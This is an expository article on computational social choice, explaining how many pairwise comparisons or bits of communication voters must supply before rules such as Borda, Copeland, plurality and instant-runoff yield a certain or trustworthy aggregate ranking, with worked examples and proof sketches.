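# How many pairwise comparisons voters must supply before an aggregate ranking can be trusted

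## What do voters report, and when can the combined ranking be trusted?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' separate preferences into one decision. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet laid much of its groundwork in France in the 1780s. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, date the computer science branch of the field to the early 2000s. Computer scientists brought with them the practical question of how much people have to report before anyone can work out what the group prefers.

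Suppose a city asks its residents to rank 20 spending proposals. Few people can easily put 20 things in order. Choosing between two proposals at a time is easier, but 20 proposals make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, which take about sixteen minutes at five seconds an answer. Many residents will leave before the end, and others may answer in haste. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, argue that the amount voters must communicate matters more in practice than computing time, because communicating takes effort from voters while a machine does the computing.

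The m proposals are the alternatives, and the n residents are the voters. A ranking orders all m alternatives from best to worst, without ties. A profile is the list of all n voters' rankings. A voting rule is a procedure that turns a profile into a winner or into an aggregate ranking, which is a single order of all the alternatives for the whole group. A comparison query is a question such as "do you prefer a to b?", and its answer gives one bit of information.

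Partway through the questioning, the city has only a partial profile, which consists of the answers so far and whatever follows from them. Many full profiles may still fit, and Brandt and colleagues call each one a completion. A voter who has answered one question about four alternatives still has 12 possible rankings out of 24, and the number of completions is the product of these counts across voters. In one of the handbook's examples, with four voters and four alternatives, one ranking is complete and three have gaps, which leaves 144 completions. The theory assumes that every voter has a full ranking in mind, even if the organiser doesn't know it.

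### Six voting rules on one profile

Let five voters rank four alternatives as follows, best first.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | a, b, c, d |
| 3 | c, b, d, a |
| 4 | c, d, b, a |
| 5 | b, d, c, a |

*Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2014) defines all of the rules below, which are standard.

Under plurality, the alternative with the most first-place votes wins. Here a and c tie with two each, b has one, and d has none.

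Under Borda, an alternative earns one point for each alternative ranked below it on each ballot, so a first place is worth m − 1 points and a last place zero. The scores are 10 for b, 9 for c, 6 for a and 5 for d. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) divides each score by the highest possible total, here 15, so that scores lie between 0 and 1. This gives 0.67 for b and 0.60 for c.

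Copeland's rule compares each pair of alternatives by majority vote and gives the winner a point. Alternative b beats a and c by three votes to two and d by four to one, so it is a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other. Alternative c beats a and d, and d beats a, so the Copeland scores are 3 for b, 2 for c, 1 for d and 0 for a.

Ranked pairs starts from the same majority votes but considers them in order of pairwise margin, the number of voters who prefer one alternative minus the number who prefer the other. Starting with the largest margin, it fixes each result in the aggregate ranking and skips any that contradicts the results already fixed. The two four-to-one results, each with a margin of 3, put b and c above d. The four narrower results, such as b over c with a margin of 1, fit without conflict, and the final order is b, c, d, a.

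Under Bucklin, an alternative's score is the smallest k for which more than half of the voters rank it among their top k, and the alternative with the lowest score wins. Four of the five voters rank b in their top two, and no other alternative is in the top two of more than two voters, so b wins.

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to their next surviving choice. Alternative d is eliminated first, then b. Voter 5's ballot now skips d and counts for c, which beats a by three to two. Reversing the order of elimination gives a full ranking.

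| Rule | Winner | Full order |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a and c tie | a and c, b, d |
| Borda | b | b, c, a, d |
| Copeland | b | b, c, d, a |
| Ranked pairs | b | b, c, d, a |
| Bucklin | b | b, c and d, a |
| IRV | c | c, a, b, d |

Alternative a therefore shares first place under plurality but comes last under Copeland, and IRV eliminates the one alternative that beats all the others head to head. A combined ranking can be right or wrong only relative to a rule. Once the city has chosen a rule, the correct result is the one that rule would give with every voter's full ranking.

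Even when voters give full rankings, the combined order may not be obvious. Suppose three voters have the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, which forms a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle. Conitzer (2014) explains in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* that no aggregate ranking can agree with all the majority votes in a cycle. Borda and Copeland leave the alternatives tied in this example, since each has three Borda points and one majority win. Asking more questions would not help, because the voters' full rankings are already known.

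### Learning one voter's ranking

The city can learn a resident's whole ranking with fewer than 190 answers because preferences in a ranking are transitive. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, they also prefer a to c, so the city doesn't need to ask them to compare a and c. Conitzer points out that finding a ranking through comparison queries is the same problem as sorting a list, which computer scientists have studied for decades.

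Merge sort is one good method. It splits the alternatives into two halves, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results by repeatedly comparing the best remaining alternative on each side. For example, voter 5, whose ranking is b, d, c, a, first reports preferring b to a and d to c. The merge then compares b with d, a with d, and a with c. These five answers give the whole ranking. The voter doesn't have to compare b with c, because b is above d and d is above c.

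Any method of finding a voter's ranking of m alternatives needs at least log2(m!) yes-or-no questions in the worst case, rounded up. There are m! possible rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), and k yes-or-no answers can form at most 2^k different sequences. If two rankings produced the same sequence, the organiser could not know which one the voter held, so 2^k must be at least m!. For ten alternatives, m! is 3,628,800 and the bound is 22 questions.

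| Alternatives | All pairs | Lower bound | Merge sort, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 25 |
| 20 | 190 | 62 | 69 |
| 40 | 780 | 160 | 177 |

Stober and Weiß (2022) report in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* that merge sort exceeds the bound by only about half a question per alternative. The Ford–Johnson algorithm, a more intricate method from 1959, meets the bound exactly for ten alternatives (22 questions) and twenty (62). The bound cannot always be reached. For 16 alternatives it is 45, but Stober and Weiß proved by exhaustive computer search that 46 questions are necessary.

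For the city, a full ranking therefore requires 62 answers per resident instead of the 190 needed to ask about every pair, which reduces the time from about sixteen minutes to about five. With 1,000 residents, the total is 62,000 answers instead of 190,000.

The website can ask fewer questions only if it chooses each one based on the resident's earlier answers. A fixed questionnaire would need all 190 pairs, because any two proposals might be adjacent in a resident's ranking, and only a direct question can settle the order of adjacent proposals. Even if the website guessed a resident's ranking correctly at the start, it would still need 19 answers to confirm it, one for each adjacent pair.

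Sorting also treats every answer as correct. Brandt and colleagues observe that a comparison may be harder for a voter who is nearly indifferent between the two alternatives, even though the reply is one bit either way. If that voter answers wrongly, transitivity spreads the error to pairs the voter was never asked about. Merge sort never checks those pairs, so the error can go unnoticed. The figure of 62 applies to voters who answer consistently and correctly.

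### Growth notation

Researchers usually describe such counts by how fast they grow. A method that needs O(m²) questions needs, for large m, at most some fixed multiple of m². Ω means at least a fixed multiple of the expression, and Θ means that both bounds hold, so the count grows at the same rate as the expression. The number of pairs is Θ(m²), while sorting needs only Θ(m log m) questions. Going from 20 to 40 alternatives multiplies the number of pairs by about four and the sorting bound by about two and a half. If each of n voters must supply a full ranking, the total is Θ(nm log m).

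A Θ result combines an upper bound, O, which comes from describing a procedure, with a lower bound, Ω, which comes from proving that no procedure can do better. The two bounds may differ for years. For the communication complexity of IRV, the number of bits voters must send in the worst case under the best possible procedure, they differed from 2005 until de Panafieu and colleagues made them match in 2026. Θ notation hides constant factors, so a method with 60 questions per voter and one with 120 can have the same Θ, even though a resident answering them on the city's website would notice the difference.

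### Certain, nearly right, probably right

The city often does not need every voter's full ranking. Conitzer separates three goals for questioning voters: finding the winner, finding the whole aggregate ranking, and learning each voter's complete preferences. Finding the winner can take far fewer questions, because the city does not need to ask how voters order alternatives that have already lost. The whole aggregate ranking is still useful, because the city will want to know what came second if the top proposal later proves unworkable.

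Suppose the five voters' rankings are combined by Borda and voter 5 has not answered anything yet. The other four voters give c 8 points, b 7, a 6 and d 3. Voter 5 can add at most three points to any alternative, so d cannot win, but each of the others still can. Voter 5 then answers three of the merge-sort questions (b over a, d over c, b over d), which leaves three possible rankings. In all of them b wins with 10 points, and no other alternative has more than 9. The winner is therefore settled two questions early, but the rest of the order is still open, since c may come second alone or tie with a.

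At that point the result is certain, meaning no completion of the missing answers can change it. An alternative that wins in every completion is a necessary winner. For the whole aggregate ranking to be certain, every position, not just the first, must be the same in every completion.

A group may settle for a result that is nearly right. If voter 5 never replies, the city may have to choose anyway. If it chooses c, the worst case is that voter 5 would have put b first and c last, which gives b 10 points and c 8. So c is at most two points short of the best alternative, on a scale that runs to 15. The same calculation gives a possible shortfall of four points for b and five for a. Brandt and colleagues call this worst-case shortfall the maximum regret of a choice, and by that measure c is the safest. But voter 5's actual ranking makes b the winner by one point. A choice with a small maximum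 regret can therefore still miss the true winner, and whether that matters depends on whether the points measure something the group cares about.

The remaining possibility is a result that is probably right. If all 24 rankings are equally likely for voter 5, then c comes first, alone or in a tie, in 17 of them, or 71 per cent. Theorists often assume that all rankings are equally likely because it makes the calculations easy, but Brandt and colleagues write that such models do not describe real preferences accurately. Randomly sampling voters or questions can give a better-founded probability, because the organiser controls the draw. In either case, the guarantee needs a stated probability of holding. When the goal is a whole ranking, it also needs a limit on how far the estimate may be from the full-information ranking, which the rule would produce from complete ballots.

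### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau is a common measure of how close two rankings are. It is the number of pairs of alternatives that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

In the five-voter profile, for example, the four alternatives make six pairs. Borda's order is b, c, a, d and Copeland's is b, c, d, a. They disagree only on the pair of a and d, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. IRV's order is c, a, b, d. It differs from Borda's on two pairs, which gives a tau of 0.33, and from Copeland's on three, which gives 0. Two respectable rules can therefore produce rankings that agree on only half the pairs, even when every ballot is complete. A simulation that reports a tau for incomplete ballots should compare them with complete ballots under the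 same rule. Otherwise the figure mixes the effect of missing answers with the effect of changing the rule.

The number of opposed pairs equals the minimum number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. For the city's 20 proposals, a tau of 0.9 corresponds to nine or ten such swaps among 190 pairs. Tau gives every pair the same weight, wherever it falls in the ranking. If an estimate reverses only the top two proposals, tau is still 0.99, but the city funds the wrong project.

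## Which combined rankings can pairwise comparisons determine at all?

Suppose the city decides not to collect full rankings. Its website shows each visitor one pair of proposals and stores the choice, but not who made it. After enough visits, the city knows what share of residents prefers each proposal in each of the 190 pairs. More visits would make these pairwise shares more precise, but the city would learn nothing else.

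The shares are 190 numbers, one for each pair of the 20 alternatives. A full description of the electorate would give a proportion for each of the 20! possible rankings, about 2.4 quintillion of them. *Introduction to the Theory of Voting*, a chapter of the handbook by Brandt and colleagues, illustrates this loss of information with a thought experiment in which every ranking is split into ordered pairs, such as "a above b", and the pairs are sorted into one bin for each two alternatives. The bins show how many voters put a above b, but not whether those same voters put b above c.

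*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two electorates that both split 50–50 on every pair of the candidates a, b and c. In the first, all six rankings are equally common. In the second, half the voters rank them a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. Yet b is the favourite of a third of the voters in the first electorate and of nobody in the second. The pairwise shares also don't show how much voters disagree about each candidate. In the second electorate, a and b have the same shares, although every voter puts b in the middle while half put a first and half put it last.

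### Borda from pairwise shares

For some voting rules none of this matters. An alternative wins one pairwise comparison on a ballot for each Borda point it earns there. Adding up over all voters gives

Borda(a) = N(a, b) + N(a, c) + N(a, d) + …

where N(a, b) is the number of voters who prefer a to b. The sum has one term for each other alternative, and it makes no difference which voter supplied which win. The five-voter profile from the previous section gives these counts.

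| | over a | over b | over c | over d | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| b | 3 | – | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| c | 3 | 2 | – | 4 | 9 |
| d | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 5 |

The row totals equal the scores from the full ballots. If the entries are shares of voters instead of counts, the average of a row is the normalised Borda score. For b, this is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.67, which is the chance that a randomly chosen voter prefers b to a randomly chosen rival.

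### Fishburn's classes

In 1977 Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules by how much of this table they use. Class C1 contains the rules that need only the winner of each pair, C2 the rules that also need the margins, and C3 all the rules that need more than the margins.

| Class | What decides the result | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Who wins each pair | Copeland |
| C2 | The pairwise margins | Borda, minimax, Kemeny, ranked pairs |
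| C3 | Something the margins leave out | Plurality, Bucklin, IRV |

Minimax ranks each alternative by its worst pairwise margin. In the example, b's worst margin is +1, a's and c's are −1, and d's is −3, so b comes first and d last. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences across all ballots. The order b, c, d, a agrees with 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 20 of the 30 individual preferences, and no other order does better, because this one matches the majority on every pair. Kemeny's ranking also has the highest average Kendall's tau with the voters' rankings, which is an equivalent way to define it.

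A platform that has the shares can therefore apply any C1 or C2 rule without asking voters anything more, though the calculation can still be hard. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) notes that finding the Kemeny winner is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Copeland, Borda and minimax scores are easy to compute, and *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) points out that each alternative's score depends only on its own comparisons. The city could therefore score a single proposal from 19 of the 190 pairs.

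The classes record whether separate pairwise comparisons are enough to determine a rule's result, not how much information the rule uses. Plurality is in C3 even though it uses only each voter's favourite, and the handbook chapter warns against concluding that Borda, which is in a lower class, needs less information.

A group with no attachment to a particular rule could choose the best C2 rule, but in the worst case it would still do a little worse than with full rankings. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) treats voters and alternatives as points in a space, where each voter prefers nearer alternatives. A rule's distortion is the worst possible ratio between the voters' total distance to its winner and their total distance to the best alternative. With full rankings, a rule can achieve a distortion of 3. With margins alone, the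 best possible distortion is between 3.1128 and 3.9312, though a rule that picks the winner partly at random can again achieve 3.

### Why the shares do not reveal the plurality winner

Consider two electorates of four voters each.

| Voter | First electorate | Second electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | b, a, c |
| 2 | c, b, a | c, a, b |
| 3 | a, c, b | a, c, b |
| 4 | b, c, a | b, c, a |

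In both electorates, voter 2's ranking is the reverse of voter 1's, and voter 4's is the reverse of voter 3's. A ranking and its reverse cancel out on every pair, so all three pairs tie 2–2 in both electorates. But a has the most first places in the first electorate, with two, and b has the most in the second. Someone who knows only the shares cannot tell the two electorates apart.

Swapping the names of a and c in the first electorate produces a third, in which every pair still ties and c has the most first places. A procedure given only the three ties must treat all three electorates the same way. Even if it picks a winner at random, at least one alternative has a chance of one third or less of being picked, and that alternative is the true winner in one of the electorates.

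Bucklin fails on the same example. In the first electorate, three of the four voters rank b in their top two and only two rank a there, so b finishes above a. In the second electorate, a finishes above b.

The problem also arises when the contest isn't close. Ouaguenouni and colleagues describe an electorate in which half the voters put a first and half put it last, with the other alternatives in random order, so every pair ties. If residents ranked 20 proposals this way, a would be the favourite of 50 per cent of them and each rival the favourite of under 3 per cent. If a and b then swapped places on every ballot, b would be the favourite of 50 per cent, but every pairwise share would stay the same.

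### Asking about more than two alternatives at a time

In *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024) used a general model to test whether pairs are just too small to determine more rankings. They had in mind platforms such as Polis, which collects opinions from the public and shows each user only some of them. In each poll in their model, the organiser names a set of at most t alternatives and learns exactly what share of the electorate holds each possible ranking of that set. Pairwise shares are the case t = 2. The organiser can run any number of polls and choose each one based on earlier results, but cannot link a person's answers across polls.

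For plurality, even t = m − 1 is not enough. The city could learn how residents rank every set of 19 proposals and still not know which of the 20 has the most first-place votes.

The proof builds an electorate in which every voter ranks a and b next to each other. Each ranking starts with a random subset of the other m − 2 alternatives in random order, followed by a and b, and then the remaining alternatives in random order. Voters rank a above b if the number of alternatives above the pair is even, and below b if it is odd. A mirror electorate follows the opposite rule. With four alternatives, eight voters are enough to show the pattern.

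| Voters | Electorate | Mirror |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | b, a, c, d |
| 1 | a, b, d, c | b, a, d, c |
| 2 | c, b, a, d | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | d, b, a, c | d, a, b, c |
| 1 | c, d, a, b | c, d, b, a |
| 1 | d, c, a, b | d, c, b, a |

Alternative a can come first only if the top group is empty. An empty group has zero members, which is an even number, so a has two first places in the original electorate and b has none. The two counts are swapped in the mirror electorate.

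If the one alternative left out of the poll is a or b, the organiser cannot see the order of those two, which is the only difference between the two electorates. If it is d, the organiser sees the rankings a, b, c; b, a, c; c, a, b; and c, b, a twice each in both electorates. In general, the missing alternative is equally likely to belong above or below the adjacent pair, so the organiser cannot tell whether the top group is even or odd, and sees a above b exactly half the time.

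Neither a nor b wins in this table, since c and d have three first places each. To make a chosen alternative win, Halpern and colleagues mix copies of the electorate under every possible renaming of the alternatives, using the mirror version whenever the renaming gives b's role to the chosen alternative. That alternative then has slightly more first places than any other, but in every poll of up to m − 1 alternatives, all rankings are equally common. There is one such mixture for each of the m alternatives so, as with the three small electorates, no procedure can guarantee finding the plurality winner with probability above 1/m, which a blind guess achieves.

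This is a worst-case result, and the worst case in the proof is a very close contest. With 20 proposals and polls of 19, the winner leads in the mixture by about one voter in five million. A city that polled sets of 19 would have little reason to worry about that particular electorate. It would have more reason to worry if it polled pairs, because the hidden difference can then be as large as 50 per cent against 3 per cent.

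The result also assumes that voters may hold any ranking. Suppose instead that the alternatives are budgets of 10, 20 and 30 million, and that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite budget and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. If 70 per cent of voters prefer 20 to 30, then 70 per cent have a favourite of 10 or 20. If 25 per cent prefer 10 to 20, their favourite is 10, which leaves 45 per cent who favour 20. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that this subtraction works for any number of alternatives, provided the organiser knows their order along the line. The four-voter electorates are not single-peaked on any line, because each of a, b and c is some voter's last choice, and single-peaked voters never rank the middle of three alternatives last.

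### Which points systems remain

Plurality and Borda are scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. Halpern and colleagues worked out exactly which scoring rules an organiser can compute from polls of t alternatives.

Take an alternative in place j on someone's ballot, and count the sets of t alternatives in which it would come kth. Such a set must contain k − 1 of the j − 1 alternatives above it and t − k of the m − j below it, so the number of sets is

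α_j^k = C(j − 1, k − 1) × C(m − j, t − k)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. For each k from 1 to t, this formula gives a list of m point values, one for each place on the ballot. The organiser can compute a scoring rule if its points are a weighted sum of these t lists. Bentert and Skowron had already shown this half of the result in 2020, in a slightly different model. The method is to poll every set of t and add up how often each alternative comes first, second and so on.

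Halpern and colleagues proved that no other scoring rule can be computed from polls of t alternatives. They placed an even-or-odd block of t + 1 alternatives at each of m − t positions in an otherwise fixed ranking. The polls cannot distinguish any of these electorates from its mirror, so a computable rule must give a and b equal scores in all of them. This puts m − t independent conditions on the m point values, leaving t degrees of freedom, which the t lists already account for. For any rule outside this family, the guarantee again drops to 1/m.

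With pairs, t = 2 and the formula gives only two lists of points. For k = 1 it gives m − j, which is Borda, and for k = 2 it gives j − 1, which is Borda reversed. In any weighted sum of these lists, the points change by the same amount from each place to the next. If the points fall, the rule ranks alternatives exactly as Borda does. If they rise, it reverses Borda's order, and if they stay level, everything ties. So Borda is the only sensible scoring rule that can be computed from pairwise shares. A platform that wants to give extra weight to first places, or one point to everything in a voter's top three out of 20, cannot do so from pairs.

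Larger sets allow rules that come closer to plurality. With four alternatives and sets of three, the organiser can use the points 3, 1, 0, 0. More generally, if a rule counts how often each of m alternatives comes first in sets of t, a second place is worth (m − t)/(m − 1) of a first place. For 20 proposals, this is 18/19 with pairs, 10/19 with sets of ten and 1/19 with sets of 19. The value reaches zero, and the rule becomes plurality, only when everyone ranks all 20.

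### Instant-runoff voting

IRV's eliminations depend on first places, and it has the same problem as plurality. Halpern and colleagues prove that polls of m − 1 alternatives cannot guarantee identifying the IRV winner with probability above 1/m either.

In their electorate, the alternatives are arranged in a circle, and almost every voter ranks last the alternative that follows their first choice. Voters who put a first put b last, those who put b first put c last, and so on. These voters divide their first places equally among the alternatives. A small remaining group, built by the even-or-odd method, leaves one alternative, say a, slightly short of first places. When IRV eliminates a, its ballots pass to every other alternative except b, which then has the fewest first places and is eliminated next. Then c is eliminated, and the process continues round the circle until only the alternative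 just before a is left. The polls are not enough to identify which alternative was short of first places at the start, so any of the m alternatives could be the winner.

A different kind of question can reverse the pattern. *Computing Voting Rules with Improvement Feedback* (Micha and Varsamis, 2025) considers showing each voter one alternative and asking for another that they like somewhat better. Voters who can't name a better one have been shown their favourite, so the organiser can count first places and find the plurality winner. But in almost every version of the model, if voters suggest only alternatives a limited number of places higher, their answers don't determine the Borda, Copeland or Kemeny winner. In the paper's simulations, though, asking these questions was sometimes a more efficient way to find Borda and Copeland winners than asking for pairwise comparisons.

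### How many polls a computable rule needs

Borda rankings can be computed from pairwise comparisons, but Halpern and colleagues show that a procedure that makes no random choices must, in the worst case, poll every pair. With m alternatives, that takes m(m − 1)/2 polls, which is of order m². For the city, it is 190 polls.

Without the result for a single pair, it can be impossible to tell which proposal has the highest Borda score and which has the lowest. Suppose half the residents rank a first, b second and the other 18 proposals in some order, while the other half put those 18 first in the reverse order, followed by a and b. Everyone prefers a to b, and all other pairs tie. Proposal a then has the highest Borda score and b the lowest. If everyone swaps a and b, b has the highest score and a the lowest, but of the 190 polls, only the one between a and b changes.

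Polling larger sets reduces the number of polls. A set of five covers ten pairs, so the city would need at least 19 such polls. Choosing pairs at random helps less. With m alternatives, a randomised procedure that polls a fraction δ of the pairs can guarantee finding the Borda winner with probability at most δ + 1/m, so polling half of the city's pairs gives at most 55 per cent. For three alternatives, Halpern and colleagues found that the exact probability is one third with one poll, no better than guessing, and one half with two.

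Looking for a Condorcet winner takes far fewer polls. Procaccia (2008), in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem*, showed that 2m − ⌊log2 m⌋ − 2 polls are enough for m proposals, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and that no method can guarantee an answer with fewer. For 20 proposals, that is 34 polls. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) traces the same bound to Balasubramanian and colleagues in 1997.

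The procedure starts with a knockout tournament, in which the majority's choice in each pair advances. Each poll removes one proposal, so 19 polls reduce 20 proposals to one. A Condorcet winner never loses a poll, so if there is one, it survives. The survivor has already met at least four opponents, and up to 15 more polls test it against the rest. In the five-voter profile, b beats a, c beats d, b beats c, and a fourth poll confirms that b also beats d.

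The saving is possible because a single defeat rules an alternative out, whereas under Borda an alternative can lose one pair narrowly and make up for it elsewhere. But 34 polls may show only that there is no Condorcet winner, and even when there is one, they don't put the other 19 proposals in order. The city can't fill the gaps by transitivity, as it could for a single resident, because majority results can form any pattern, including cycles. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) cites a 1987 theorem by Debord that implies this: every weighted tournament (a complete set of pairwise margins) comes from some profile.

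### Linked answers

These limits don't apply to the sorting method in the previous section, because the organiser knows which answers came from the same person. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, the organiser can use both answers to choose that person's next question. In that section, 62 comparisons were enough to find a resident's whole ranking. Once the city has everyone's ranking, it can apply plurality, IRV or any other rule.

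Suppose the organiser asks each voter in the first four-voter electorate to compare a with b, and then to compare their choice with c. Voter 1 picks a both times, so a is voter 1's favourite. If the organiser records which voter gave each answer, eight answers are enough to identify all four favourites and therefore the plurality winner. If the organiser instead asks all four voters about all three pairs but keeps only the totals, the twelve answers show only that every pair is tied.

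Ouaguenouni and colleagues call this sequence of questions a chain. The winner of each comparison is compared with the next alternative, so k − 1 comparisons identify a voter's favourite among k. They prove that any method of estimating how often each of k alternatives is the favourite must ask at least one voter k − 1 or more comparisons. The city would need 19 linked answers from a resident to learn their favourite. An interactive version of IRV can begin in the same way and return to a resident only if their favourite is eliminated.

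If no resident compares more than 19 of the 20 proposals, their linked answers provide no more information than perfect polls on sets of 19 proposals would, so the impossibility result for plurality and IRV still applies.

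## How much must voters communicate to make the result certain?

Full rankings settle the result under any voting rule, but under some rules the city needs far less information. Computer scientists have worked out how much most common rules require. They measure it in bits instead of comparisons so that the results cover every kind of question, including "which proposal is your favourite?".

*Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) sets out the model that later work has used. Each voter knows only their own ranking. A protocol is a plan for questioning the voters, which fixes who answers first, what they are asked, and how each later question depends on the replies so far. *Information and Representation in Computational Social Choice* (Frank, 2011) describes a protocol as a binary tree. Each branching point belongs to one voter, who sends a 0 or a 1,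 and each end point is labelled with a winner.

We count only the bits that voters send, because a computer sends the organiser's messages. The length of the longest path through a protocol's tree is the most bits that voters may have to send under that protocol. The communication complexity of a rule is the smallest such maximum among all protocols for the rule.

If each voter sends a full ranking, the result is certain under every voting rule. With n voters and m alternatives, this takes n × log2(m!) bits, which is of order nm log m. For 1,000 voters and ten alternatives, that is about 21,800 bits, or 21.8 per voter. The total is 22,000 if each voter sends a whole number of bits.

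### Fooling sets

Describing one protocol that uses little communication proves that a voting rule needs only a little. Proving that a rule needs a lot is harder, because the proof must rule out every protocol that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. Conitzer and Sandholm did this with fooling sets, a standard tool in communication complexity.

A fooling set is a collection of profiles that all have the same winner, but in which any two profiles can be mixed to give a different winner. A mixture of profiles P and Q takes each voter's ranking from either P or Q. If a rule has a fooling set of K profiles, every protocol for that rule needs at least log2 K bits in the worst case.

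1. A protocol that never uses more than k bits can produce at most 2^k different sequences of replies.
2. If K is larger than 2^k, two profiles in the fooling set, P and Q, must produce the same sequence.
3. Now take any mixture of P and Q. The first voter to answer has either their ranking from P or their ranking from Q, and sends the same bit in both cases. The second question is therefore the same as well, and so is the reply to it. Continuing in this way, the mixture produces the same sequence as P and Q.
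4. The organiser sees only the replies, so the protocol gives the mixture the same winner as P and Q. For at least one mixture that winner is wrong. A correct protocol therefore needs 2^k to be at least K.

Suppose 1,001 voters choose between a and b by majority. Alternative a wins in every profile where 501 voters prefer a and 500 prefer b. Any two of these profiles differ on some voter who prefers a in the first and b in the second. Changing that voter's preference in the first profile leaves 500 for a and 501 for b, so b wins. The profiles therefore form a fooling set, and there are about 2^995.7 of them, so every protocol needs at least 996 bits. This bound is five bits below the exact requirement of 1,001, since the first 1,000 replies may split evenly.

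Conitzer and Sandholm's lower bounds hold even for nondeterministic protocols, in which someone who has already seen every ranking chooses what each voter reveals, and the replies only have to prove the result to an observer. Knowing the right questions in advance would therefore not reduce the required communication below these bounds.

### Costs of the common rules

De Panafieu and colleagues group the rules by whether they require low, medium or high communication. Their 2026 result for instant-runoff voting (IRV) completes the second row of this table.

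| Bits required, by order of growth | Rules |
|---|---|
| n log m | Plurality, plurality with runoff |
| n(log m)² | IRV |
| nm | Voting trees, Bucklin, approval voting, finding a Condorcet winner |
| nm log m | Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs |

Under plurality, each voter names a favourite among the m alternatives, which takes log2 m bits. Plurality with runoff adds a vote between the two leading alternatives, which takes one more bit per voter. A voting tree is a knockout tournament with a fixed bracket. It has m − 1 majority votes, each taking one bit from every voter.

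Under Bucklin, an organiser who asked for each voter's first place, second place and so on until some alternative reached a majority might have to collect half of every ranking, which again takes communication of order nm log m. Brandt and colleagues describe a better method by Conitzer and Sandholm, which finds the winning score by repeatedly halving the range of possible scores.

With 16 alternatives, each voter first reports which eight are in their top half, using one bit per alternative. If some alternative is in the top half of most ballots, the winning score is at most eight, and the next question is about the top four. Voters then send bits only for the eight alternatives in their top half, because the others cannot be in their top four. If no alternative has a majority, the next question is about the top twelve, and voters send bits only for the eight outside their top half. Either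 way, each question takes half as many bits as the one before. The total is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30 bits per voter, compared with 45 for a full ranking. With m alternatives, the total stays below about 2m bits per voter.

The table omits minimax, which this literature calls maximin, because Conitzer and Sandholm write that their upper and lower bounds for it do not match, and no later paper appears to have closed the gap. Brandt and colleagues nevertheless list it at nm. Since full rankings are always enough, the communication required is between nm and nm log m.

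The order of the table is almost the reverse of what pairwise shares would suggest. Plurality requires the fewest bits, even though pairwise shares cannot determine its result. Borda is among the rules that require the most, although the shares are enough to determine its result. This is because the polls in the previous section supplied exact totals for the whole electorate without counting the communication needed to obtain them, while here every voter's contribution to a total has to be collected.

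Storing the totals afterwards takes little space. Frank contrasts communication complexity with compilation complexity, which is the space needed to record some voters' ballots so that more ballots can be added later. Under the Borda rule, 1,000 voters' rankings of ten alternatives reduce to ten scores of at most 9,000, which fit in 140 bits.

### The lower bound for Borda

Plurality counts only each voter's first choice, but under Borda, moving an alternative by one place on one ballot changes its score, which can change the winner in a close contest. A small fooling set shows how this forces voters to reveal almost all of their rankings. Suppose there are two voters and ties go to a.

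| | Profile P | Profile Q | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, b, c, d | a, c, b, d | a, b, c, d |
| Voter 2 | d, c, b, a | d, b, c, a | d, b, c, a |

In both P and Q, the second ballot is the reverse of the first, so every alternative has three points and a wins on the tie-break. In the mixture, the two ballots are not exact reverses, and b beats a by four points to three.

The same construction works for any number of alternatives and any even number of voters. In each pair of voters, the first ranks a first and the others in any order, and the second has the reverse ranking. All alternatives tie in every such profile, so a wins. If two profiles differ, the first voter in some pair ranks at least one alternative higher in one profile than in the other. Combining that voter's ballot from the profile where the alternative stands higher with the second voter's ballot from the other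 profile gives the alternative at least one extra point, so it wins.

Each pair of voters can use any of (m − 1)! orders, so the fooling set has ((m − 1)!)^(n/2) profiles. The logarithm of that number is n/2 × log2((m − 1)!), which grows like nm log m. For 1,000 voters and ten alternatives it is about 9,235 bits, or 42 per cent of the number needed to collect every ranking in full. In the worst case, therefore, no protocol for Borda can save more than a constant factor over collecting full rankings.

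All of these profiles are ties. Service and Adams (2012) point out in *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules* that in Conitzer and Sandholm's own fooling sets, the winner leads by a constant number of points. That lead becomes negligible as the election grows. Service and Adams showed that an organiser who accepts a candidate with a nearly best Borda score needs only on the order of nm bits.

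These bounds are for finding the winner, but they also apply to finding the whole aggregate ranking. The ranking includes the winner, so finding it can't take less communication. For Borda, Copeland and ranked pairs, the two tasks take the same order of communication, since n full rankings are enough for both. Under plurality, finding the whole ranking also takes no more communication than finding the winner, because both depend on the same list of favourites.

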